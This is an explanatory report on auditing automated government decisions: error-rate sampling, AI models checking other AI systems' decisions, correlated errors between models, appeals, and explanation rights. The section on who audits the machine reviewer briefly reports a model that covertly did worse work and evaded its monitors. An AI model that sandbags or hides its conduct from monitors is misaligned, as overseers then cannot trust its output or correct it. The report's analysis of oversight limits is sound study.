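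These estimates will soon determine large bills for some states. Under a budget law of July 2025, states with rates of 6% or more must start paying part of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. For the first year, a state can choose to use its rate from either 2025 or 2026. After that, the bill depends on the rate from three years earlier, according to Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025).

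| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this band in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | Delayed by a year or two | 6, plus Washington, DC |

CBPP, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the cost-sharing, estimates that states would pay about $9 billion in the first year. Because only the worst performers qualify for a delay, a state that lowers its error rate can end up paying sooner. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and may now owe about $100 million. New York's rate of 13.18% is 0.15 points too low to qualify for the delay, and its bill could reach $1.15 billion.

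Differences this small are well within the range of chance. *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, says each state reviews roughly 1,000 cases a year. If SNAP's error rate were the share of cases with errors, a 6% rate based on 1,020 reviews would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. This is only a rough guide because the actual rate is measured in dollars, but Nebraska, at 5.90%, could easily have landed above 6% with a different random sample of the same households.

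The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* reports that states have questioned whether such small samples represent all their SNAP households. It hardly matters that 1,000 is a tiny fraction of a large caseload, so the objection is weak on that ground. It is much stronger against using the samples to place states in cost-sharing brackets, because an estimate that can distinguish South Dakota's error rate from Alaska's is too imprecise to decide whether a state with a rate near 6% should pay nothing or 5% of its benefit costs.

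The rate also omits wrongful refusals, because it counts only errors in payments and a refused household receives none. The separate sample of refusals measures these mistakes, but the state's bill does not depend on it, so refusing a doubtful case is safer for the state's budget. CBPP reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible people to get benefits. The benefits agency would create the same incentive if it judged its system by overpayments alone.

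### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals of rulings on their benefits. For nearly 15 years, it picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce how many decisions courts sent back.

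The attorneys reviewed a random sample of drafts, so researchers could compare the reviewed decisions with the others as in an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them across nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals succeeded. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

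Over the same period, the Board told Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when the attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Ho and colleagues blame the Board's two aims. Every error the attorneys reported lowered the accuracy figure on which others judged the Board, so the programme rewarded a very forgiving definition of error. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress "with the appearance of accuracy".

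Veterans choose which decisions to appeal and tend to pick those they think they can win, so the three-quarters figure does not mean that most of the Board's decisions were wrong. The court also often returns a case because the Board explained its decision badly, which doesn't settle whether the veteran should have won. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed decisions is better evidence because it avoids this selection. It shows that the attorneys' work did not remove the faults the court was finding.

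A later audit found gaps in how the Board calculated its accuracy rate and kept the data behind it. The Board wanted a margin of error of five percentage points each month and assumed that 90% of decisions were accurate, so the formula gives a sample of 138 cases. It reviewed about 137 a month from its older appeals system and somewhat more from the new one. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified for Congress's audit office that the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the new system in 2022. This implied that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions contained errors.

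But the attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable". One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked it. The auditors could not verify the Board's figures because it had lost the original data for two of the four years. The Board also did not track whether judges had corrected the errors before the decisions went out. It disagreed with a recommendation to study whether its judges decided similar cases consistently. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, from the law firm CCK Law, reports that in 2026 the court was still returning about 80% of the Board decisions it reviewed.

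### People outside the sample

An outsider could draw a well-designed sample of 1,825 cases, check them against approved policy and report an error rate with a known margin, however many decisions the system makes. There is also a legal argument for sampling. Ho, Marcus and Ray read the American constitutional right to due process as protecting the accuracy of a system as a whole. They add that individual rights of appeal do little for people who lack the money or knowledge to use them, whereas a random sample includes such people.

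An error rate describes the whole set of decisions and does not show which ones are wrong. If the estimate is 5% with a margin of one percentage point, between 400,000 and 600,000 of the agency's decisions are probably wrong. The claimant whose file contains a stranger's income has about a one in 5,500 chance of being in the sample. If she is not in it, the audit does not show whether her refusal followed the policy. The agency could truthfully tell her that about 95% of its decisions are correct, but that would not explain why it refused her.

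In SNAP, when a reviewer finds that a sampled household received too little, the state must pay it the shortfall. A household outside the sample with the same mistake in its file gets nothing from the review unless somebody looks for the mistake.

A sampling audit also depends on records for every case. Nobody knows in advance which files the auditor will pick, so the agency must keep the inputs, the policy version and the authorisation for all ten million decisions. Suppose the auditor finds 91 wrong decisions among 1,825 and another 37 she cannot judge because records are missing. The error rate in her sample could then be anything from 5% to 7%, before she allows for chance. Dropping the 37 files would hide the problem, especially if the system loses records most often when something goes wrong. USDA requires a corrective plan from any state that completes fewer than 98% of its required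 SNAP reviews.

With good records, an error found in the sample can help auditors identify people outside it who were affected by the same error. If the sample includes the file with the stranger's income, the auditor may find that the system matched tax records by name without checking dates of birth. If the agency had recorded how it made each match, it could then search for every claimant it had matched the same way.

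## Using AI to review AI decisions

A sampling audit leaves most wrong decisions uncorrected, because nobody reads the files outside the sample. A *machine reviewer*, an AI system that checks the decisions of another system, can read every file and pass the doubtful ones to people. At the benefits agency, it might work like this:

1. The machine reviewer receives the claimant's file, the policy version in force, the decision and the reason for it.
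2. It checks the decision against the file and the policy, and gives it a score for how likely it is to be wrong.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the case goes to an official. Otherwise the decision stands.
4. The official spends ten minutes on the case and records whether the decision was wrong.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges, distinguishes models that judge only the material they are given from systems that carry out explicit checks. This matters when a claimant's file contains a stranger's income, because a model that reads only the file cannot detect that the income is not hers.

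### What the flags cost

Suppose 10,000 of the ten million decisions are wrong. The machine reviewer catches 90% of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Right decisions | 199,800 | 9,790,200 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 208,800 | 9,791,200 | 10,000,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged decisions takes 34,800 hours, or about 21 people, while reviewing all of them would take 1.67 million hours, or 1,010 people. But only 9,000 of the flags, about 4%, point to a real error. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 999 to one, so flagging even 2% of them by mistake produces far more false alarms than real errors. The other 1,000 wrong decisions are never flagged, so nobody reviews them.

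An official who reviews 45 flags a day would find about two real errors, and she may get used to dismissing the rest. That estimate assumes she recognises every error. If she and her colleagues also overturned 1% of the correct decisions they saw, they would add about 2,000 errors.

The agency can move the threshold. A lower threshold might catch 99% of the errors but also flag 10% of the correct decisions. Only 100 errors would pass, but 102 people would have to review about a million files. A higher threshold might catch 60% of the errors and flag 0.2% of the correct decisions. That would need fewer than three people but let 4,000 errors through. The director must approve the threshold, as with the triage limits.

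The number of flags also grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With the same reviewer, a billion decisions a year would produce almost 21 million flags, enough work for about 2,100 people.

### Correcting the machine's count

If the agency reported the share of decisions its machine reviewer had flagged, it would put its error rate at 2.1%, about 21 times the true figure. The agency can correct this estimate by having people label a sample of decisions as right or wrong and comparing their labels with the machine's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a formula for this correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

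Let *θ* be the true share of wrong decisions, *q*₁ the share of wrong decisions that the machine flags, and *q*₀ the share of right decisions that it leaves alone. The share it flags, *p*, is made up of real errors and false alarms:

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving this for *θ*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

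*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the agency, this is (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.00088 / 0.88, which is the correct 0.1%.

The formula is sensitive to small mistakes in its inputs when errors are this rare. If the agency estimates from the human sample that the machine leaves 98% of right decisions alone but the true figure is 97.9%, the estimated number of wrong decisions rises from 10,000 to about 21,000. If the true figure is 98.1%, the estimated number is negative. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the agency would need about 25 times as many human labels for a given precision as it would if people reviewed a random sample without using the machine.

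The correction works better when errors are common and the machine is accurate. Even in the best case, when half the decisions are wrong, a machine that is equally reliable on right and wrong decisions must be correct about 85% of the time for the correction to beat a sample reviewed only by humans. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. None was accurate enough, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

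Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced another method. It starts from the machine's count and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample, scoring each wrong decision 1 and each right one 0:

estimate = share flagged among all cases + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose 12% of the decisions in the agency's 300,000 good-cause cases are wrong. A machine reviewer that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the right decisions will flag 15.2% of all cases. In a random sample of 900 cases, people find 108 wrong decisions and the machine flags 137, so the machine's rate is 3.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from 15.2% gives an estimated error rate of 12.0%. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the 900 human labels alone.

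Across all ten million decisions, this method would be less precise than the human sample alone, because false alarms would add more noise than correct flags would remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting the weight given to the machine's labels, where one gives the original method and zero ignores the labels. The best weight here would be about 0.04, and the agency could shrink its human sample by only about 4%.

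### When the cases change

The agency will want to reuse its human labels, because they are the expensive part. Rogan–Gladen allows the error rate to change as long as the machine still flags the same shares of wrong and right decisions. Prediction-powered inference needs the average gap between human and machine labels to stay the same, and Lee and colleagues show that this fails when the error rate changes. Suppose the agency labelled its 900 good-cause cases in January and still uses those labels in June:

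| What changed after January | True error rate | Share flagged | Rogan–Gladen estimate | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 15.2% | 12% | 12% |
| Errors doubled | 24% | 25.4% | 24% | 22.2% |
| Errors doubled, and the machine catches only 60% of them | 24% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

In the last row, the error rate has doubled, but both methods show only a modest rise. This could happen if a new version of the deciding model gave more persuasive reasons for its mistakes.

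A machine reviewer's reliability can depend heavily on which model's work it checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is one for a perfect judge and zero for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large marked two small models' answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. This number is the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects results for the judge's errors, so a low score magnifies any mistake in the labels. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. An agency that replaces the model making its decisions therefore needs new human labels, even if it keeps the same machine reviewer.

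The reviewer can change too, for example when its supplier updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes that the reviewer repeatedly re-score a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. Because the cases stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the reviewer. But this would not reveal the problem in the last row of the table if the reviewer stayed the same and the errors became harder to spot. To detect that, people have to label new cases picked at random.

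### Errors that both systems make

A machine reviewer that catches 90% of errors in a test may catch far fewer of the deciding system's own errors, because the two systems may find the same cases difficult. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept something false:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

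Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the models err independently. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit they are not entitled to. The deciding system wrongly pays 10% of them, and a second model that reads the same files would wrongly pay 5%.

| Correlation | Claims that both would wrongly pay | Share of the first system's 10,000 errors that pass |
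|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 2,460 | 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 5,000 | 50% |

The second model is 95% accurate on these claims in every row, so its accuracy alone does not show how much it adds.

Measurements suggest models share many errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

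Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

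Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items, and the panel's vote was right on 72.0%, barely more than the best model's 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used

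effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. People disagreed about many of these items as well, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

A large panel of models can still be less safe than the average correlation between pairs suggests. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share their pairwise correlations predicted, although this figure rests on only 17 such problems. Voting or choosing among the models' answers could not have produced a correct answer to any of them.

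Using a reviewer model from a different company may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, the second model exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes. These models judged fixed claims independently, and errors may be more correlated when one model reads another's work.

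The agency could detect some shared errors without human labels by asking both models whether "she had good cause" is true, then separately asking whether "she did not have good cause" is true. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if both models do this, they share an error. But this test misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on in their written answers were false, but such contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of the agreed claims false.

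The case of the stranger's income shows why different evidence can matter more than a different model. Many models could read the same tax record and approve the refusal, but a short program comparing dates of birth would catch the mistake.

### Insight at the US Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration has used software with checks of this kind on disability decisions, though people wrote them. Kurt Glaze, one of the agency's attorneys, proposed the software, called Insight, in 2015. It scans a decision and raises about 30 kinds of flag for possible errors and contradictions.

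Glaze and colleagues explain that Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the decision's text, adds data the agency already holds about the claimant, and applies both fixed rules and machine learning. For example, it can check whether an age rule cited in the decision fits the claimant's recorded date of birth. The developers could build this because disability decisions follow a five-step sequence and staff write them from templates, so each finding appears in a predictable place. They also had a large archive of past decisions to draw training examples from. Insight does not decide claims or recommend a remedy, and staff see a reminder on its screen to treat the flags as a starting point.

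The appeals office started a pilot in January 2017, in which 46 analysts used Insight on 660 decisions. It offered Insight to all its analysts that August. Hearing offices adopted it in stages from September 2017 to September 2018. Their decision writers had to use it for decisions fully in the claimant's favour, but its use remained voluntary for appeals.

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, describes the appeals office's own study of about 50,000 cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users. Senior staff sent back 12.6% of users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of non-users'. Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case. Since analysts chose whether to use Insight, some of the difference may come from more careful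 analysts choosing it.

A second study found that more than 86% of the flags were correct for the two types it examined. The benefits agency's 4% is much lower mainly because its errors are so rare. Insight checked decisions that averaged almost one recorded error each, so its flags were much more likely to be correct.

The inspector general could not tell whether Insight had improved hearing decisions or reduced the number sent back on appeal, because the agency had not collected the data. The appeals office stopped tracking results after five months because updating the reports by hand took too much work. In a survey, 219 of 274 users thought the flags were accurate, but one user reported that Insight had missed several legal errors in a decision.

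The agency's policy office, which is responsible for the disability rules, had never reviewed the flags. Each flag relies on an interpretation of those rules, so Insight was showing staff across the country what counted as an error based on interpretations the office hadn't approved. The agency agreed to have the office review the flags.

### Who audits the machine reviewer

The main argument for having AI supervise AI is volume. A machine reviewer can check all ten million decisions before the letters go out, including those about people who would never complain.

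In BLOG@CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the software engineer Rahul Chandel argues that oversight must work as fast as the systems it governs. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, but legal and compliance review delayed each new algorithm by weeks. He wants software to enforce rules that people have set, correct violations and log its actions.

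One reader objected that a governing body must be separate from what it governs, and compared AI reviewing AI to companies writing and enforcing their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, and that he meant routine compliance work, not high-stakes decisions such as medical coverage. Refusing a benefit is more like deciding medical coverage than sending messages, so his argument may not apply to the agency's most important decisions.

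The agency could answer part of the objection by having the national audit office choose and run the machine reviewer. Somebody would still have to check that reviewer. A third model could do it, but it might share the same errors and would need checking itself. Monitors may also miss some of what models do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly doing worse work on some tasks. At some point, people have to compare the machine reviewer's verdicts with the facts.

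Three reviewers could check in a year whether errors are getting through. About one in 9,800 unflagged decisions is wrong, so if they review about 29,000 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Measuring what share of errors the machine catches takes much more work. To estimate a 90% catch rate to within five percentage points, reviewers need about 138 wrong decisions. Finding that many would mean reviewing about 138,000 random files, which would take 14 people a year. The agency could instead plant known errors in copies of old files, which takes much less work, but the machine may detect planted errors more easily than real ones.

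Unlike the number of flags, the number of files people must label to measure the machine reviewer does not grow with the number of decisions. At the same error rate, an agency that made a billion decisions a year could still measure its reviewer with 138,000 files. People could therefore keep auditing the reviewer even when there were too many decisions for them to review. They would have to label the files without seeing the reviewer's verdicts, and label new files whenever the decision system, the reviewer or the mix of cases changed.

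## Appeals and the reopening of past decisions

A random sample and a machine reviewer would both probably miss the stranger's income in one claimant's file, but the claimant knows she did not earn 2,150 a month. An *appeal* lets her say so and requires someone to look at the decision again. Appeals direct scarce review time to cases where the person affected has noticed a possible error.

Suppose a million of the benefits agency's ten million decisions a year are refusals, and 20,000 of them are wrong. If 20% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 1% of the other refused claimants do, the agency receives 13,800 appeals, of which 4,000 are justified. Reviewers would find an error in 29% of these cases, compared with 2% of refusals picked at random. At an hour each, the appeals would occupy about eight of the roughly ten reviewers the agency has left after its other checks.

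The other 16,000 wrongly refused claimants would get nothing. Appeals also reveal few mistakes in claimants' favour, because people who receive too much have little reason to appeal.

### What an appeal needs

To appeal, a claimant has to know that the agency has made a decision. A refusal letter makes this clear, but if an automatic monthly reassessment cuts her payment from 410 to 350, she may not notice, or may assume that the rules have changed. The agency should notify her of the decision and tell her where to appeal and by when.

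She then needs a reason she can check. "Refused under clause 1: income exceeds 2,000" identifies the rule but not the mistake. "We used an income of 2,150 a month from the tax record of a person born on 9 May 1981" would let her see that the agency used the wrong person's record.

Both she and the reviewer need access to the records behind the decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work it out again and challenge it. A record can be sufficient even if the decision is wrong. In one invented example, a rule treats a change to a clinical trial as important only if it was made after the trial began enrolling patients. The record lists a start date later than the change, but the system marked the change as important. Anyone who applies the rule to the listed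 dates will get the opposite answer and have grounds for a challenge.

The reviewer has to reconsider the case from the start. Rerunning the heating program on the same file would only repeat the refusal, so she has to open the tax record and listen to the claimant. If a language model had judged "good cause", running it again might reverse the outcome by chance, which would not be a review either.

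When a claimant wins an appeal, the agency must pay the missing months. It must also correct the link to the tax record, or next month's run will refuse the claimant again. If the dispute is about a debt, the agency should stop collecting while the appeal is pending, because a late refund may not repair the damage.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some younger people with disabilities. More than half its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. Some treatments, usually expensive ones, require *prior authorisation*, which means the insurer must agree in advance that the patient needs them. Some insurers use AI to review requests for authorisation, but the published figures do not separate AI decisions from staff decisions.

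According to the health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed.

The four-in-five reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it does not show what share of all denials were mistakes. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9% of the total, and 3.6 million were never appealed. The people who appealed were not typical, and may have had stronger cases, more persistent doctors or more urgent needs. KFF also notes that a reversal can mean either that the insurer should have approved the request at first or that the appeal supplied missing paperwork.

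A random sample gives a better idea of the error rate. The US health department's inspector general randomly sampled 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of this size, that figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Some insurers had asked for more documents when the medical records were already sufficient.

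In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals probably fixed only about half of the wrongful denials.

Reversal rates also depend on what happens after the first appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a defeat there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to give in early, especially if they expect few patients to appeal. The same article gives the inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay:

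| Kind of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The success rate on appeal ranges from 36% to 95%, but the share of all denials that insurers reversed varies much less. A 95% success rate is still alarming, because it suggests that many people who did not appeal also had a good case. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* draws the same inference about nursing-home denials. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all nursing-home requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. For all three kinds of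 care, an initial denial delayed treatment by five to six days on average.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the six largest insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. Because these figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, they do not show that reversals have become rarer since 2024. Insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals, so a reported reversal rate of 0% may mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none.

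Using the reversal rate as a target could encourage an agency to make appeals harder. The benefits agency makes 20,000 wrong refusals in every row of this table, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| How easy it is to appeal | Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | Appeals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals corrected | Reviewers at an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
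| Hard: long form, short deadline | 5% | 0.1% | 1,980 | 51% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 1% | 13,800 | 29% | 4,000 | 8 |
| Easy: one click | 60% | 10% | 110,000 | 11% | 12,000 | 67 |

The easiest procedure corrects twelve times as many mistakes as the hardest, although its reversal rate is the lowest. It also needs more reviewers than the whole agency has. The director would learn more about how often the system is wrong from a random sample of refusals.

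### Billions of published reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced a much larger collection of decisions. When an online platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must send the user a *statement of reasons*. It also submits a version without personal data to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Brandes reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. The database's own earlier count was 3.8 billion in six months from 367 platforms. That is about 21 million a day, as many decisions as the benefits agency makes in two years.

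In the first half of 2025, the platforms enforced their own terms and conditions in 99% of their decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The database's earlier count classed 43% of decisions as fully automated, but this figure relies on the platforms' own descriptions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from eight large social media platforms with the same companies' periodic reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, even though it recorded making those decisions on the day the content appeared.

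The two sources also gave different counts of decisions. LinkedIn reported about four million actions that it had taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained only 150,000. X's statements arrived a median of 31 days after the decision. Trujillo and colleagues gave completeness the most weight in their assessment because researchers can often repair bad formatting but cannot reconstruct missing information.

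Many of the published reasons are too vague to check. Platforms must choose one of 17 broad categories for each decision, and the most common choice is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, attribute this partly to the design of the form. Anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms, so a platform that removes an advertisement for an unsafe toy can truthfully choose either "unsafe products" or the catch-all.

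The form also has a free-text field for explaining why the content broke the rule. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 did not explain this in any free-text field. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know the content's date and had entered the decision's date so that it could upload the statement. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes then checked. But the examples show that a required field does not guarantee a meaningful answer, since software that only looks for blanks would accept "VIDE".

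None of the 25 statements included information on how to appeal, because the database has no field for it. Platforms must include this information in the statement they send to the user, which may contain more detail than the public one.

Users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures in about two years, according to the European Commission, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Like Medicare patients who appeal, these users are self-selected, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. The reversals still show that platforms got a very large number of decisions wrong, or at least could not defend them.

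Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, after an average of 65 days. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides them like this:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
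| Found for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review. Counting defaults, users won 88% of the time, but a default does not show whether the platform's decision was right. The problem of missing content was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users asked the centre to review a suspension, but it received the content it needed for fewer than 150 decisions. Platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content. The centre's decisions are not binding, so a user who wins by default may still not get the account back, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried out the decisions.

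Unfounded complaints are a problem for platforms too. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals*, an analysis of the platforms' own figures, counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, about 1.52 million of them at YouTube. A benefits agency could not reasonably treat claimants this way. If software began to write appeals for everyone the agency refused, the agency would need more reviewers or would have to sort the appeals before reviewing them.

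### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice then had to decide how much information this phrase requires.

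In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but does not have to disclose the algorithm. If it believes the information would reveal a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which assesses the claim. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses what this means for companies.

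The benefits agency could meet this standard by telling a refused claimant that it had averaged her pay over 12 months, compared the result with a limit of 2,000 and used a figure of 2,150 from the tax office. Sending her the heating program's code would not be enough. If a language model had judged whether a claimant had good cause, an explanation could be just as clear but false.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as Brandes describes it, a person affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems also has the right to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This may help someone if an official signed their refusal after reading a model's recommendation, but it would probably not cover the heating program.

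Both rights mainly help people who ask for an explanation. If the agency included the income figure and its source in every refusal letter, the claimant would not need to know that she had a right to them.

### Finding everyone affected by a faulty rule

A successful appeal can also help people who never appealed, provided that the agency can find them. Suppose a tribunal rules that "children" in the heating rule includes 18-year-olds who are still at school. Version 1 counted only under-18s, so some families with three children faced the limit of 2,000 instead of 2,600. If each decision stores its rule version and the path the program took, the agency can list everyone who may have lost money with one query:

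```
find     heating supplement decisions
where    rule version = 1
and      result = "refused: income over limit"
and      income is above 2000 and no more than 2600
```

The query leaves out families with incomes above 2,600 because the correct rule would have refused them too. Suppose it returns 40,000 households. The agency cannot decide their cases by running a corrected program on the existing files, because version 1 did not collect information about 18-year-olds at school. It has to check school records or write to the households. If 3,000 qualify, one family's appeal will have led to payments for all of them.

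If a programmer had typed 1,900 instead of 2,000, the fault would be easier to correct than some others, because the agency could rerun the stored incomes and pay what it owed without asking anybody for more information. Faults such as a stranger's income in someone's file need a different search. The agency could not find the people affected by searching for a rule version, because the program applied the right rule to them.

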